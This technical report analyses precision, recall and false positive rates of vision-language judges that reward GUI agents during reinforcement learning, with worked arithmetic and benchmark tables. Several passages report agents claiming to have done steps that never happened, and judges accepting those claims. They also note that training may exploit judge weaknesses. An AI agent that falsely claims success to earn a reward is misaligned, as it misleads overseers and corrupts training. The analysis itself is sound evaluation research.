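# Precision and recall of vision-language model judges used as rewards for training GUI agents

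## What are precision and recall when a model's verdict is the reward?

A GUI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer or phone through the graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and menus that people use. It receives a screenshot, clicks or types, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it declares itself finished or runs out of steps. One attempt at a task is called a run. Developers often improve these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and an algorithm makes the actions in rewarded runs more likely in future. Increasingly, a second model decides which runs to reward. This vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text as input) goes through the record of a finished run and returns success or failure. Researchers call it a verifier, an evaluator, a critic or a reward model, and this report calls it a judge.

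A judge can err by accepting a failed run (a false positive) or rejecting a successful one (a false negative). Many people who train GUI agents think that false positives do more harm, and that a judge should give up some recall for higher precision. To assess that view, we need exact definitions of precision and recall, and some idea of how the judge is used in training.

### The training cycle

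*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a training cycle that needs no human labels. The language model GPT-4o receives a screenshot of a computer in a random state and proposes tasks that a user might want done there. The agent attempts each task 64 times, and the runs differ because it samples its actions with some randomness. The judge, an open vision-language model called Qwen2.5-VL-32B, then receives the instruction and every screenshot from a run and assesses whether the run succeeded. The team queries the judge four times per run and combines the answers into a single reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

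The update compares each run with the other runs on the same task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the run's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the run's advantage. Suppose the judge accepts 16 of the 64 runs. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted run has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected run about −0.58. Every action in a run gets the run's advantage, and the update makes actions more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all 64 verdicts agree, there is nothing to compare, so the team leaves the task out. The updated agent then attempts more tasks.

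Other teams use different setups, but all depend on the judge's verdict in the same way. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, sample four runs per task where Yang and colleagues sample 64. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, give their judge only the last screenshot and the instruction, and their algorithm compares each run with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent phone agent, notes that in this kind of training the direction of the update comes entirely from the reward. No later step checks the reward, so a run that the judge accepts by mistake has the same weight in the update as a real success.

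The older source of verdicts is a scripted checker, hand-written code that inspects files or system state once the run is over. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks that much of this research relies on, uses such scripts. They take a lot of work to write because the code has to anticipate the different ways a task can end. That work grows with the number of tasks, and Yang and colleagues generated more than 4,000 for the desktop. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) calls checking the system state for each of its tasks infeasible. Sumyk and Kosovan add that desktop applications rarely expose a machine-readable sign that a task is complete. Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out in *OSReward* (2026) that scripts also can't judge recorded runs, which leave no live machine to inspect. Human labellers could handle all these cases, but Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours of human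 work on 1,019 runs, and training uses far more runs than that.

### What counts as an error

We need a correct answer to tell whether a verdict is wrong, and for GUI tasks the correct answer can be somewhat unclear. Researchers usually take it from human annotators, who follow a rule. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that this user would accept rounding $5.95 to $6 but not the purchase of a warranty that nobody requested. Sun and colleagues are stricter, and count an answer as a failure if the agent never obtained or verified it through the computer, even if it happens to be right. Yang and colleagues instruct their judge to fail a task that the agent completes midway and then undoes.

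Scripted checkers can also misjudge whether a run succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a human audit of the scripts in OSWorld-Verified, an updated release of OSWorld. Every run that the scripts had accepted was a real success, but one annotator found 37 real successes among the rejected runs and the other found 35. In one of them, the agent had switched Chrome to Korean with shell commands, which the script did not allow for. In another, it had correctly identified a photograph of Mount Hua and saved it as "Mount Huashan.jpg", a name missing from the script's list. "Successful" therefore means successful according to the human labels, and every measure below depends on the rule the labellers followed.

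With the labels in hand, each verdict falls into one of four classes.

A true positive is a successful run that the judge accepts. For example, an agent told to take a photo opens the camera and captures the picture, and the judge returns 1.

A true negative is a failed run that the judge rejects. Yang and colleagues include an example in their judge's instructions, in which the task is to back up the e-mails in a Thunderbird folder called "Bills" to a Google Drive folder. The agent selects both e-mails and opens the "Save As" dialog. In the last screenshot the dialog is still open and nothing shows that the agent saved anything, so the right verdict is 0.

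For *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of human-labeled runs for testing judges, the Youtu-Agent Team examined 53 mistakes made by one judge. In one false positive, the agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge overlooked the gap and accepted the run. In one false negative, the agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, and the judge had to infer the click from two consecutive screenshots. It treated the dialog as unconfirmed and rejected a successful run.

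Some false positives and false negatives occur because the screenshots don't show the program's real state. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several Windows applications, reports false positives when another window covers that state, and false negatives when the agent reaches the right state and then minimises the window that displayed it. Occasionally no screenshot shows the evidence. The Youtu-Agent Team mentions an agent that compressed an image to under 600 KB, as the task required, in a program that didn't display file size, so a judge that saw only the screenshots could not tell whether the agent had succeeded.

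### The measures

TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative runs. Five ratios of these counts recur in the literature.

| Measure | Out of | The share that | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | accepted runs | really succeeded | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Recall (R) | successful runs | the judge accepts | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate (F) | failed runs | the judge accepts | FP / (FP + TN) |
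| Specificity | failed runs | the judge rejects | TN / (TN + FP), or 1 − F |
| Negative predictive value | rejected runs | really failed | TN / (TN + FN) |

The "out of" column matters most because it shows which runs each measure is calculated over. Recall, specificity and false positive rate measure how often runs that actually succeeded or failed receive a given verdict. Precision and negative predictive value measure how often a given verdict is correct. A training algorithm receives only verdicts, so precision and negative predictive value describe the quality of the signal that reaches the agent. The Youtu-Agent Team therefore groups these two under "reward reliability", and recall and specificity under "sample efficiency".

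Names for these measures vary between papers. Sun and colleagues call recall "success recall" and specificity "fail recall". Sumyk and Kosovan use the two error rates, the false positive rate F and the false negative rate 1 − R.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern failed runs that the judge accepts. A false positive rate of 10% means that the judge accepts one in ten failed runs. The share of accepted runs that are failures can be higher or lower than 10%, because it also depends on how many of the runs failed.

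The dependence follows from counting. Let p be the agent's success rate, the share of its runs that really succeed, and take N runs. Of these, pN succeed, and the judge accepts a share R of them, which gives pRN true positives. The other (1 − p)N runs fail, and the judge accepts a share F of those, which gives (1 − p)FN false positives (here F times N). Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

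precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Li and colleagues derive the same formula from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a verdict given the truth into the probability of the truth given a verdict.

Suppose a judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% scores 1,000 runs. If the agent succeeds half the time, the judge accepts 450 of the 500 successes and 50 of the 500 failures. Precision is 90%, because 450 of the 500 accepted runs are successes. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the same judge accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Precision is then 50%, so half of the runs that the update strengthens are failures.

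| Success rate | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27 | 3 | 97 | 873 | 22% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 97% | 69% |

The judge is right about 900 of the 1,000 runs in every row, so you can't tell from its 90% accuracy alone that most of the rewards at the top of the table go to failed runs. The last column shows the opposite trend. When the agent is weak, nearly every rejected run is a failure, but when it is strong, almost a third of rejected runs are successes. As the agent improves, the main problem therefore shifts from rewarding failures to rejecting successes.

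The odds that an accepted run is a real success are the ratio of true positives to false positives, which equals the odds that any run succeeds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by R / F. For this judge R / F is 9, so an agent that succeeds half the time yields nine real successes for every false positive, and an agent that succeeds 10% of the time yields one. For the second agent, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 50% to about 53%, while halving the false positive rate to 5% lifts it to 67%. Li and colleagues note more generally that cutting false positives helps most when the success rate is low, as it is early in training or on hard tasks.

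A judge's errors can cancel out when it is used to score an agent, but not when it is used to train one. In the worked example, at a 50% success rate, the judge accepts 500 runs, so the measured success rate is also 50%, because the 50 false positives offset the 50 false negatives. Training uses each run's label separately, and 100 of those labels are wrong. Sun and colleagues observe that when small changes to a judge's input flip individual verdicts, the flips likewise average out in an evaluation but remain as errors in a reward.

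### A property of the judge and the agent together

Precision depends on the share of successful runs in the test set as well as on the judge, so a published figure partly reflects the share its testers chose. Li and colleagues deliberately kept the mix close to even, testing judges on 700 successful and 709 failed runs. *CUARewardBench* has 139 successes and 133 failures. Successes make up 43% of the full set of runs in *OSReward* and 30% of its harder subset, where a judge that rejected every run would score 70% accuracy. Because accuracy can mislead in this way, Sun and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the plain average of recall and specificity, which does not depend on the mix.

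An agent in training can fail far more often than it succeeds. Yang and colleagues' two agents initially succeeded on 3.0% and 17.7% of OSWorld's tasks. If those were also the success rates in training, the judge in the worked example would have a precision of about 22% with the first agent and 66% with the second. Training raised the weaker agent's success rate to 4.9%, which alone would raise the judge's precision to about 32%. These precision figures are illustrations, since the agents trained partly on generated tasks, where their true success rates may well differ.

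Within a single training batch, the success rate also varies from task to task, and so does precision. On a task the agent cannot do at all, the success rate p is zero and every accepted run is a false positive. With 64 attempts and a false positive rate of 10%, the judge would accept six or seven runs on average. If its errors were independent across runs, it would reject all 64 only about one time in 850, so a rule that drops tasks with no accepted runs would almost never drop this one. In practice, errors on similar runs are probably correlated, which makes it more likely both that the judge rejects every run and that it accepts many.

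The calculations above keep R and F fixed as p changes, but R and F can change too. Harder tasks lower the success rate and can also produce failures that are more difficult to recognise. The hard subset of *OSReward* consists largely of runs on which trained annotators disagreed, many of them failures whose records look like those of finished tasks. Every judge that Sun and colleagues tested did worse on this subset than on the full set. Training also changes the agent's runs, possibly in ways that exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a judge's robustness under sustained training as an open problem. Sumyk and Kosovan found that the same judge's error profile varied between macOS, Windows and Linux, and they estimated its two error rates separately for each.

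## How often do judges accept failed runs?

The precision of a judge's rewards depends on its recall R, its false positive rate F and the agent's success rate p. Researchers can measure R and F before training by running the judge on recorded, human-labeled runs and counting the disagreements. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their estimates of F range from about 1% to more than 50%, depending on the model behind the judge, the evidence it receives and the difficulty of the runs.

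### Early tests on web and desktop agents

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve judges on 1,302 runs in which agents built on four language models attempted browser tasks, from online shopping to routine work in an IT department. Experts on web agents labeled every run, and none of the judges reached 70% precision against those labels. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading a text outline of the final page, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures. It also rejected 17% of the successes. With a screenshot of the final page instead of the outline, its precision was 68.1%.

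The same judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, and 63.0% on WorkArena++, which has more complex tasks in the same software. The agents presumably succeeded less often on the complex tasks, which by itself lowers precision, and their failures may also have been harder to recognise.

The Youtu-Agent Team ran a similar test on desktop agents. It took 272 runs from published attempts at OSWorld by seven agents, which had success rates of 25.9% to 50.8% on that benchmark. The team left out tasks that no agent had solved, tasks that nearly all of them had solved, and runs of 25 steps or more. Annotators checked whether the computer ended up in the state the instruction asked for and whether the agent had caused harmful changes along the way. The team used open models as judges because it wanted judges that others could afford to run for large-scale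 training. The table shows the judges' results with the prompt that Yang and colleagues wrote for their own judge in *ZeroGUI*.

| Judge | Precision | Recall R | False positive rate F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.8% | 74.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.9% | 80.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.0% | 75.5% | 33.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 69.0% | 71.9% | 34.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 69.0% | 78.4% | 36.8% |
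| GLM-4.5V | 76.8% | 92.8% | 29.3% |

Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but they queried it four times per run and combined the answers. A single query accepted more than a third of the failed runs. If those error rates held for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, only about one in five accepted runs would be a real success.

The GUI-Owl models are GUI agents built by further training Qwen2.5-VL, and this training didn't consistently make them better judges. The small GUI-Owl beat the small Qwen model, but the 32B version did slightly worse than the model it came from. The team noticed that the 32B version wrote much shorter reasoning before its verdicts, and suspects that the agent training had weakened its general reasoning. Another model, trained specifically as a judge on 860 runs of 43 Chrome tasks, accepted only 20.1% of the successes among these more varied runs, with a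 precision of 70.0%.

The best precision of any single judge was 82.9%, which GLM-4.5V reached with a stricter prompt and lower recall.

### Twenty-seven judges on the same runs

Sun and colleagues tested newer and stronger judges on a wider range of runs. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and other annotators screened them down to about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators labeled each run independently after reading every screenshot, thought and action. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and chose the label. The final set had 440 successes and 579 failures.

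Every judge received the instruction, the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at each step, and the last five screenshots. The table lists seven of the 27 judges. Its last two columns show precision, calculated from the error rates on the full set, first at the benchmark's own success rate of 43% and then at 10%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall R | F, full set | F, hard set | Implied precision at p = 43% | Implied precision at p = 10% |
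|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 12.2% | 32.3% | 85% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 19.7% | 54.5% | 79% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | 95.2% | 21.4% | 56.1% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 7.8% | 22.7% | 88% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 31.0% | 82.8% | 70% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.5% | 58% | 17% |

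Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge. If an agent succeeds in 43% of its runs, about 86% of the runs this judge accepts would be real successes. If the agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, that share falls to 48%, so slightly more than half of the rewards would go to failures. Qwen3-VL-30B recognised nearly every success but also accepted more than half of the failures, so its precision is 58% at the 43% success rate and 17% at the 10% rate.

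When the agent's success rate is below about 11%, most of the runs that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts are failures. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the threshold is about 35%. All of these calculations assume that R and F stay the same as the success rate changes, which probably makes the judges look better than they are.

Accuracy is a poor guide to precision here. GPT-5.2 ranked fifteenth of the 27 judges in accuracy because it rejected 27% of the successes, but it accepted the smallest share of failures. Its implied precision is higher than that of Claude Opus 4.8 at any success rate. Someone choosing a judge for training by accuracy alone would pass over GPT-5.2. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much the missed successes harm training, which accuracy doesn't measure.

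Twenty-three of the 27 judges recognised successes more reliably than failures. Pooled together, the judges wrongly accepted about three runs for every one they wrongly rejected. Among the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. A little of this imbalance arises because the benchmark has more failures than successes, and the rest is a bias towards leniency. A judge with equal error rates on failures and successes would have a ratio of about 1.3 to one.

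On the hard set of 284 runs, the judges' accuracy fell by 20 to 43 percentage points, to an average of 52%. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every failure in this set, rejecting only 1.5% of them, or about three. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures, but because failures make up 70% of the set, about 60 of the roughly 120 runs it accepted were failures. These runs were chosen because they are deceptive, so the figures don't describe a typical training batch. They may describe the part of a batch where the judge's verdict matters most, which is the runs where the agent almost finishes the task or appears to.

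The best judges are expensive to use for training. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run (200 updates on 16 tasks, with 16 attempts per task) needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. A project may need many such runs. Open models are cheaper, but the ten in this test accepted between 20.8% and 53.7% of the failures. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 45.1% of the failures, while the 8B model of the same family accepted 40.1%.

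The rate of improvement among newer models is also unclear. GPT-4o, from 2024, accepted 31.0% of the failures, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, accepted 12.1%. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, accepted 12.2% but recognised more of the successes than GPT-5 (91.8%, up from 86.8%). Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting improved its accuracy by only 1.4 points. The newest judges in the test are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, so judges released since then may make fewer errors.

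### Why judges accept failed runs

Sun and colleagues had a strong vision-language model sort the judges' errors into types, and people checked the results. In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run in which the agent had stopped short of the goal. This was the most common error for each of the 27 judges and made up at least 48% of each judge's errors. The judges also accepted failed runs in which the agent's wrong actions looked plausible in the record or its errors left no trace in the final screens.

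In one such run, the agent had to run "git status" in a terminal. The command never appeared on the screen, but judges believed the agent's claim that it had done the work. In another, an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, although the formula returned zero and the source data next to it was clearly nonzero.

Cases like these suggest that judges give more weight to the agent's written account than to the screenshots. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the judges' input at a time. Showing the last three screenshots instead of the last five changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts. For comparison, asking the same judge again about the same run, with some randomness in its sampling, reversed 6% to 9%. Removing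 the reasoning but keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

They conclude that the verdict depends mainly on the text, and that this makes the judges lenient, because an agent that confidently announces success can mislead them. I think the experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Removing the text made the judges less accurate overall, so it evidently contains information they need, such as what the agent typed into a web page several screens earlier. A more direct test would remove only the agent's closing claim of success and count how many failures the judges still accept. The explanation does fit the individual cases, though, and it fits the judges' acceptance of these runs despite a prompt warning that the action history might claim success incorrectly.

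On the hard set, judges caught planning and reasoning failures more often than perception failures, in which the agent misread the screen. A planning mistake often shows in what the agent writes. If the agent misreads a number, its written account will repeat the wrong number, and a judge can catch the error only by checking the screenshot.

The errors that the Youtu-Agent Team examined were more varied. Of the 53 mistakes that GLM-4.5V made with the stricter prompt, 19 came from faulty reasoning, 16 from misread screenshots, 9 from misunderstood actions and 8 from missing knowledge of the software. In the one remaining case, the screenshots didn't contain the evidence. The judge accepted one failed run because it lacked the knowledge that Ubuntu has separate settings for text size and screen magnification. The task was to enlarge the text, but the agent magnified the whole screen instead.

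Faulty reasoning can also make a judge too strict. In one case, an agent had correctly set the decimal separator to a comma. The judge first assessed this as correct, then reversed its assessment over a long argument.

With this prompt, GLM-4.5V made about 22 false positives and 32 false negatives, based on the published rates. With the *ZeroGUI* prompt, it made about 39 false positives and 10 false negatives on the same runs. Leniency therefore depends partly on the prompt, even if most judges tend to be lenient by default.

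Judges also accept failed runs more often when the runs are long. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's scripted checkers, the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% once runs went past 16 steps. They attribute this to the judges' five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm that an agent completed everything a long task required. That seems plausible, but adding screenshots may not fix the problem. When they varied the number from one to sixteen on their own benchmark, they found no trend in accuracy. Perhaps it matters more which screenshots the judges see.

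### Judges that look for specific evidence

Rosset and colleagues built a judge around that idea. A model first turns the task into a list of criteria without seeing the run, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant screenshots for each one. The judge also checks for side effects that nobody requested before deciding whether the task succeeded.

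The team compared this judge with two earlier ones for web agents. The evaluator from the WebVoyager benchmark receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer in a single prompt. WebJudge first extracts the key points of the task, then selects relevant screenshots and considers them together with the list of actions. All three judged runs by the small web agent Fara-7B. In-house experts had labeled 140 of these runs, and outside annotators working through the company Browserbase had labeled another 106.

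| Judge | Model | F, in-house labels | R, in-house labels | F, outside labels | R, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Rosset and colleagues' judge | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

Rosset and colleagues argue that their advantage comes from the judge's structure and owes little to the newer model, because the older judges' overall agreement with people improved only modestly when they switched to GPT-5.2. But with in-house labels, the switch cut WebVoyager's false positive rate from 45% to 10%, while its recall fell from 76% to 56%. The new structure seems to keep false positives low with a smaller loss of recall.

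The 1% figure may be too low. Judging from the published rates, the in-house set contains only about 60 failed runs, so one error more or less would change the figure noticeably, and a true rate of 5% wouldn't be very surprising. The team had also used this set while developing the judge over 32 rounds of experiments. The 8% from the outside annotators is probably a better guide to new runs.

The gap between false positive rates of 1% and 8% matters a lot when the agent is weak. If 10% of runs succeed, the judge's precision is 88% with the rates from the in-house set but 49% with those from the outside set, so about half of its rewards could go to failed runs. The lower figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's precision in the *OSReward* test.

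*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* adopted WebJudge's design after testing it against the voting judge from *ZeroGUI* on 500 runs by a Qwen3-VL-Plus agent on Ubuntu and Windows. Human annotators agreed with WebJudge on 90.0% of the runs and with the voting judge on 76.6%. WebJudge's F1 score was 77.3% and the voting judge's was 66.5%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

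The paper doesn't give precision or recall separately, but we can narrow them down. WebJudge's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 50 runs, and the voting judge's differed on 117. Combining these totals with each judge's F1 score gives 85 true positives for WebJudge and 116 for the voting judge.

There were therefore at least 116 real successes. WebJudge missed at least 31 of them, so at most 19 of its 50 errors were false positives. It missed at most 50, so there were at most 135 real successes. The voting judge missed at most 19 of those, so at least 98 of its 117 errors were false positives. This assumes that the F1 scores are for the success class and that both judges were scored against the same labels for the same 500 runs.

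On those assumptions, between 50% and 54% of the runs that the voting judge accepted were real successes, compared with at least 82% for WebJudge. The voting judge recognised at least 86% of the successes, and WebJudge recognised between 63% and 73%. WebJudge therefore accepted far fewer failures but missed more successes, a difference that F1 and agreement don't show.

The annotators in this study saw the judges' verdicts before assessing them, which might have inclined them to agree. The results imply a false positive rate of at most 5% for WebJudge, compared with 22% and 40% when it used o4-mini in the web study. The model, tasks and labels all differ between the studies, so a judge's design alone doesn't determine its error rate.

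### How reliable are the labels?

All of these rates depend on the labels researchers compare the judge against. Labels from scripted checkers can make a good judge look lenient, because the checkers reject some successful runs. Lù and colleagues compared the official checkers of their web benchmarks with experts' labels and found that the checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, meaning they rejected nearly half of the runs that experts considered successful.

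Suppose we tested a perfect judge, one that always agreed with the experts, against those checkers. Its measured precision would be only 55.9%, because the checkers confirm only that share of real successes, and this would hold however often the agent succeeded. Its measured recall would be 83.8%, because the checkers also accept some failures that the judge would reject. A developer who relied on the checkers might wrongly conclude that the judge was far too lenient and make it stricter.

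Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with scripted checkers on about a quarter of desktop verdicts, and that 88% of the judges' apparent errors on OSWorld were false positives. Some of these may have been correct verdicts, because scripts can reject successful runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* describes an audit in which the updated OSWorld's scripts accepted no failed runs but rejected about three dozen successful ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than measured. How much higher is hard to say without human labels for the same runs. They also found the judges lenient when compared with human labels, so that finding doesn't depend on the scripts.

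Human annotators also disagree and make mistakes. The three annotators in the *OSReward* study all agreed on 75% of the runs. Senior reviewers resolved the others and discarded 109 runs with remaining quality problems. This makes the benchmark cleaner than real training data, where nobody removes such runs before the judge scores them. The reviewers also re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set and corrected 18 wrong labels.

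A few wrong labels can noticeably change a low false positive rate. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 64 of the 579 runs labeled as failures. If 3% of those 579 runs were actually successes, the judge would probably have accepted about 16 of them, and its true false positive rate would be about 8.5% instead of 11.1%. At a success rate of 10%, its precision would rise from 48% to about 54%. The 3% is hypothetical, but the labels are uncertain enough to matter for the better judges. The same error rate would make almost no difference for Qwen3-VL-30B.

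People can also be too generous. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts in Lù and colleagues' study had labeled successful, and considered 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. If that proportion held across the whole benchmark, and judges accepted the disputed runs as often as the others, a measured precision of 70% would fall to about 51% under the stricter guidelines. Thirty runs are too few for a reliable estimate, and part of the disagreement is surely about what counts as success. In the original study, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs checked.

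*Agentic Reward Modeling* points out that human evaluators also struggle when the decisive evidence never appears on the screen. Lù and colleagues let their annotators inspect the web environment itself when the screenshots weren't enough. Without that access, an annotator, like the judge, may have to decide whether to believe the agent.

Rosset and colleagues also measured how people responded to their judge's reasoning. The outside annotators labeled each run without seeing the judge's verdict, then read the verdict and its justification. They changed 16.6% of their answers about whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers think the judge found failures that the annotators had missed. That is probably true of many cases, especially where the mistake was in one screenshot of a long run. But a detailed argument can also persuade someone to abandon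 a correct answer, and labels revised after reading the judge's verdict are not an independent check on the judge.

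## Why can rewarding a failure do more damage than missing a success?

Yang and colleagues report that false positives affected their agents more than false negatives did. They suggest that positive rewards are probably more informative for improving the agent, so too many wrong ones distort what it learns. Negative rewards give less targeted guidance, so errors in them matter less. Sumyk and Kosovan similarly argue that a false positive reinforces incorrect behaviour, while a false negative mainly makes rewards rarer and slows learning.

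Neither paper derives its explanation from the learning update, but the update is simple enough to check the explanations against. Results below without a cited paper follow by arithmetic from the definitions of the success rate p, recall R and false positive rate F.

### Imitating the accepted runs

The simplest way to train on a judge's verdicts is to have the agent imitate only the runs the judge accepts. A failed run that the judge accepts (a false positive) then becomes a training example with the same weight as a correct one, while rejecting a successful run (a false negative) only removes a correct example, which the developer can replace by collecting more runs.

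If an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, the judge from the earlier worked example (R = 90%, F = 10%) passes 90 successes and 90 failures per 1,000 runs into the training set. A stricter judge that accepts 45% of successes and 1% of failures would pass 45 successes and 9 failures. Over 2,000 runs, the stricter judge would also pass 90 successes, but only 18 failures. Collecting more runs with the first judge wouldn't help, because half of the runs it accepts would still be failures.

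If the agent learns to reproduce the accepted runs in proportion to how often they appear, its new success rate equals the judge's precision. Each round of collecting and imitating runs therefore multiplies the agent's odds of success by R / F. This ratio is 9 for the first judge, so the success rate rises from 10% to 50% after one round and 90% after two. For the stricter judge the ratio is 45, and the success rate reaches 83% after one round. The more lenient first judge also improves the agent, but lowering F speeds up the improvement far more than raising R does.

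False negatives still do harm. If the agent solves a task once in 64 attempts and the judge rejects that run, the task contributes no correct example to training.

### Errors that depend only on the outcome

Most of the training methods described so far also learn from rejected runs, by making their actions less likely. Assume for now that the judge's errors depend only on whether a run succeeded, so that every success has the same chance R of acceptance and every failure the same chance F. Let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then:

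expected reward = F + (R − F) × y

The average reward for every run includes a constant F, whatever the outcome. This constant cancels out of the expected update because the probabilities of all possible runs sum to one, so the update can't make them all more likely. The rest of the average reward is the true outcome multiplied by R − F. As long as R is larger than F, the agent with the highest true success rate also has the highest acceptance rate, and the expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect judge but is scaled by R − F.

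*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for language models scored by an automatic checker. It also proves that subtracting the group's average reward does not change the direction of the expected update. Sumyk and Kosovan use the same formula for their judge of final screenshots.

In this model the two kinds of error count equally. A strict judge that accepts 80% of successes and no failures has an R − F of 0.8, and so does a lenient judge that accepts every success and 20% of failures. The expected updates are therefore identical, even though at a 10% success rate the strict judge has a precision of 100% and the lenient one 36%. In every 100 runs, the lenient judge rewards 18 of the 90 failures, but it picks them at random, so no particular way of failing is favored, and failures still receive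 less reward on average than successes.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) models how R − F, known in statistics as Youden's index, affects a whole training run. The model predicts that the share of failures falls towards zero if R − F is positive, that the agent drifts without improving if it is zero, and that the agent gets worse if it is negative. As long as R − F is positive, errors therefore slow learning but don't change where the agent ends up. With R − F at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. The model requires the agent to succeed occasionally, because the update can only amplify successes that occur.

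El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) disagree about the end point in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Many training setups, including that of Yang and colleagues, penalise the agent for moving away from the original model. Judge errors weaken the reward but not this penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the agent then settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with a perfect judge, however long training lasts. The size of the gap depends on the penalty's weight. With the weight of 0.001 that Cai and colleagues used, the formula gives a final success rate of almost exactly 100% both for a perfect judge and for one with R − F at 0.8. The penalty alone therefore probably explains little of the damage in setups like that of Cai and colleagues. It seems likelier that training ends before the slower learner catches up.

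This model describes only the average update, for which precision has no special importance and the best judge is the one with the largest R − F. Real updates use a limited number of runs, and the number of wrong labels among them depends on how many runs succeed and how many fail. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, adding five percentage points to F creates 45 more wrong labels per 1,000 runs, while taking five points from R creates 5. At that success rate, the variance of the reward between runs is about 2.7 times as high with the lenient judge above as with the strict one, so an equally reliable update would take very roughly 2.7 times as many runs. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the strict judge would have the higher variance by the same factor.

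### What the group comparison changes

The group comparison that Yang and colleagues use comes from an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If the judge accepts k of the G runs in a group, the advantages are:

accepted run: +√((G − k) / k)

rejected run: −√(k / (G − k))

| Accepted runs out of 64 | Advantage of each accepted run | Advantage of each rejected run |
|---|---|---|
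| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 48 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 60 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 |

The update gives the rarer verdict the larger weight. This is useful when the judge is right, because a single success in 64 attempts is valuable information. But if all 64 attempts fail and the judge marks one as a success, that false positive gets the same weight of +7.94.

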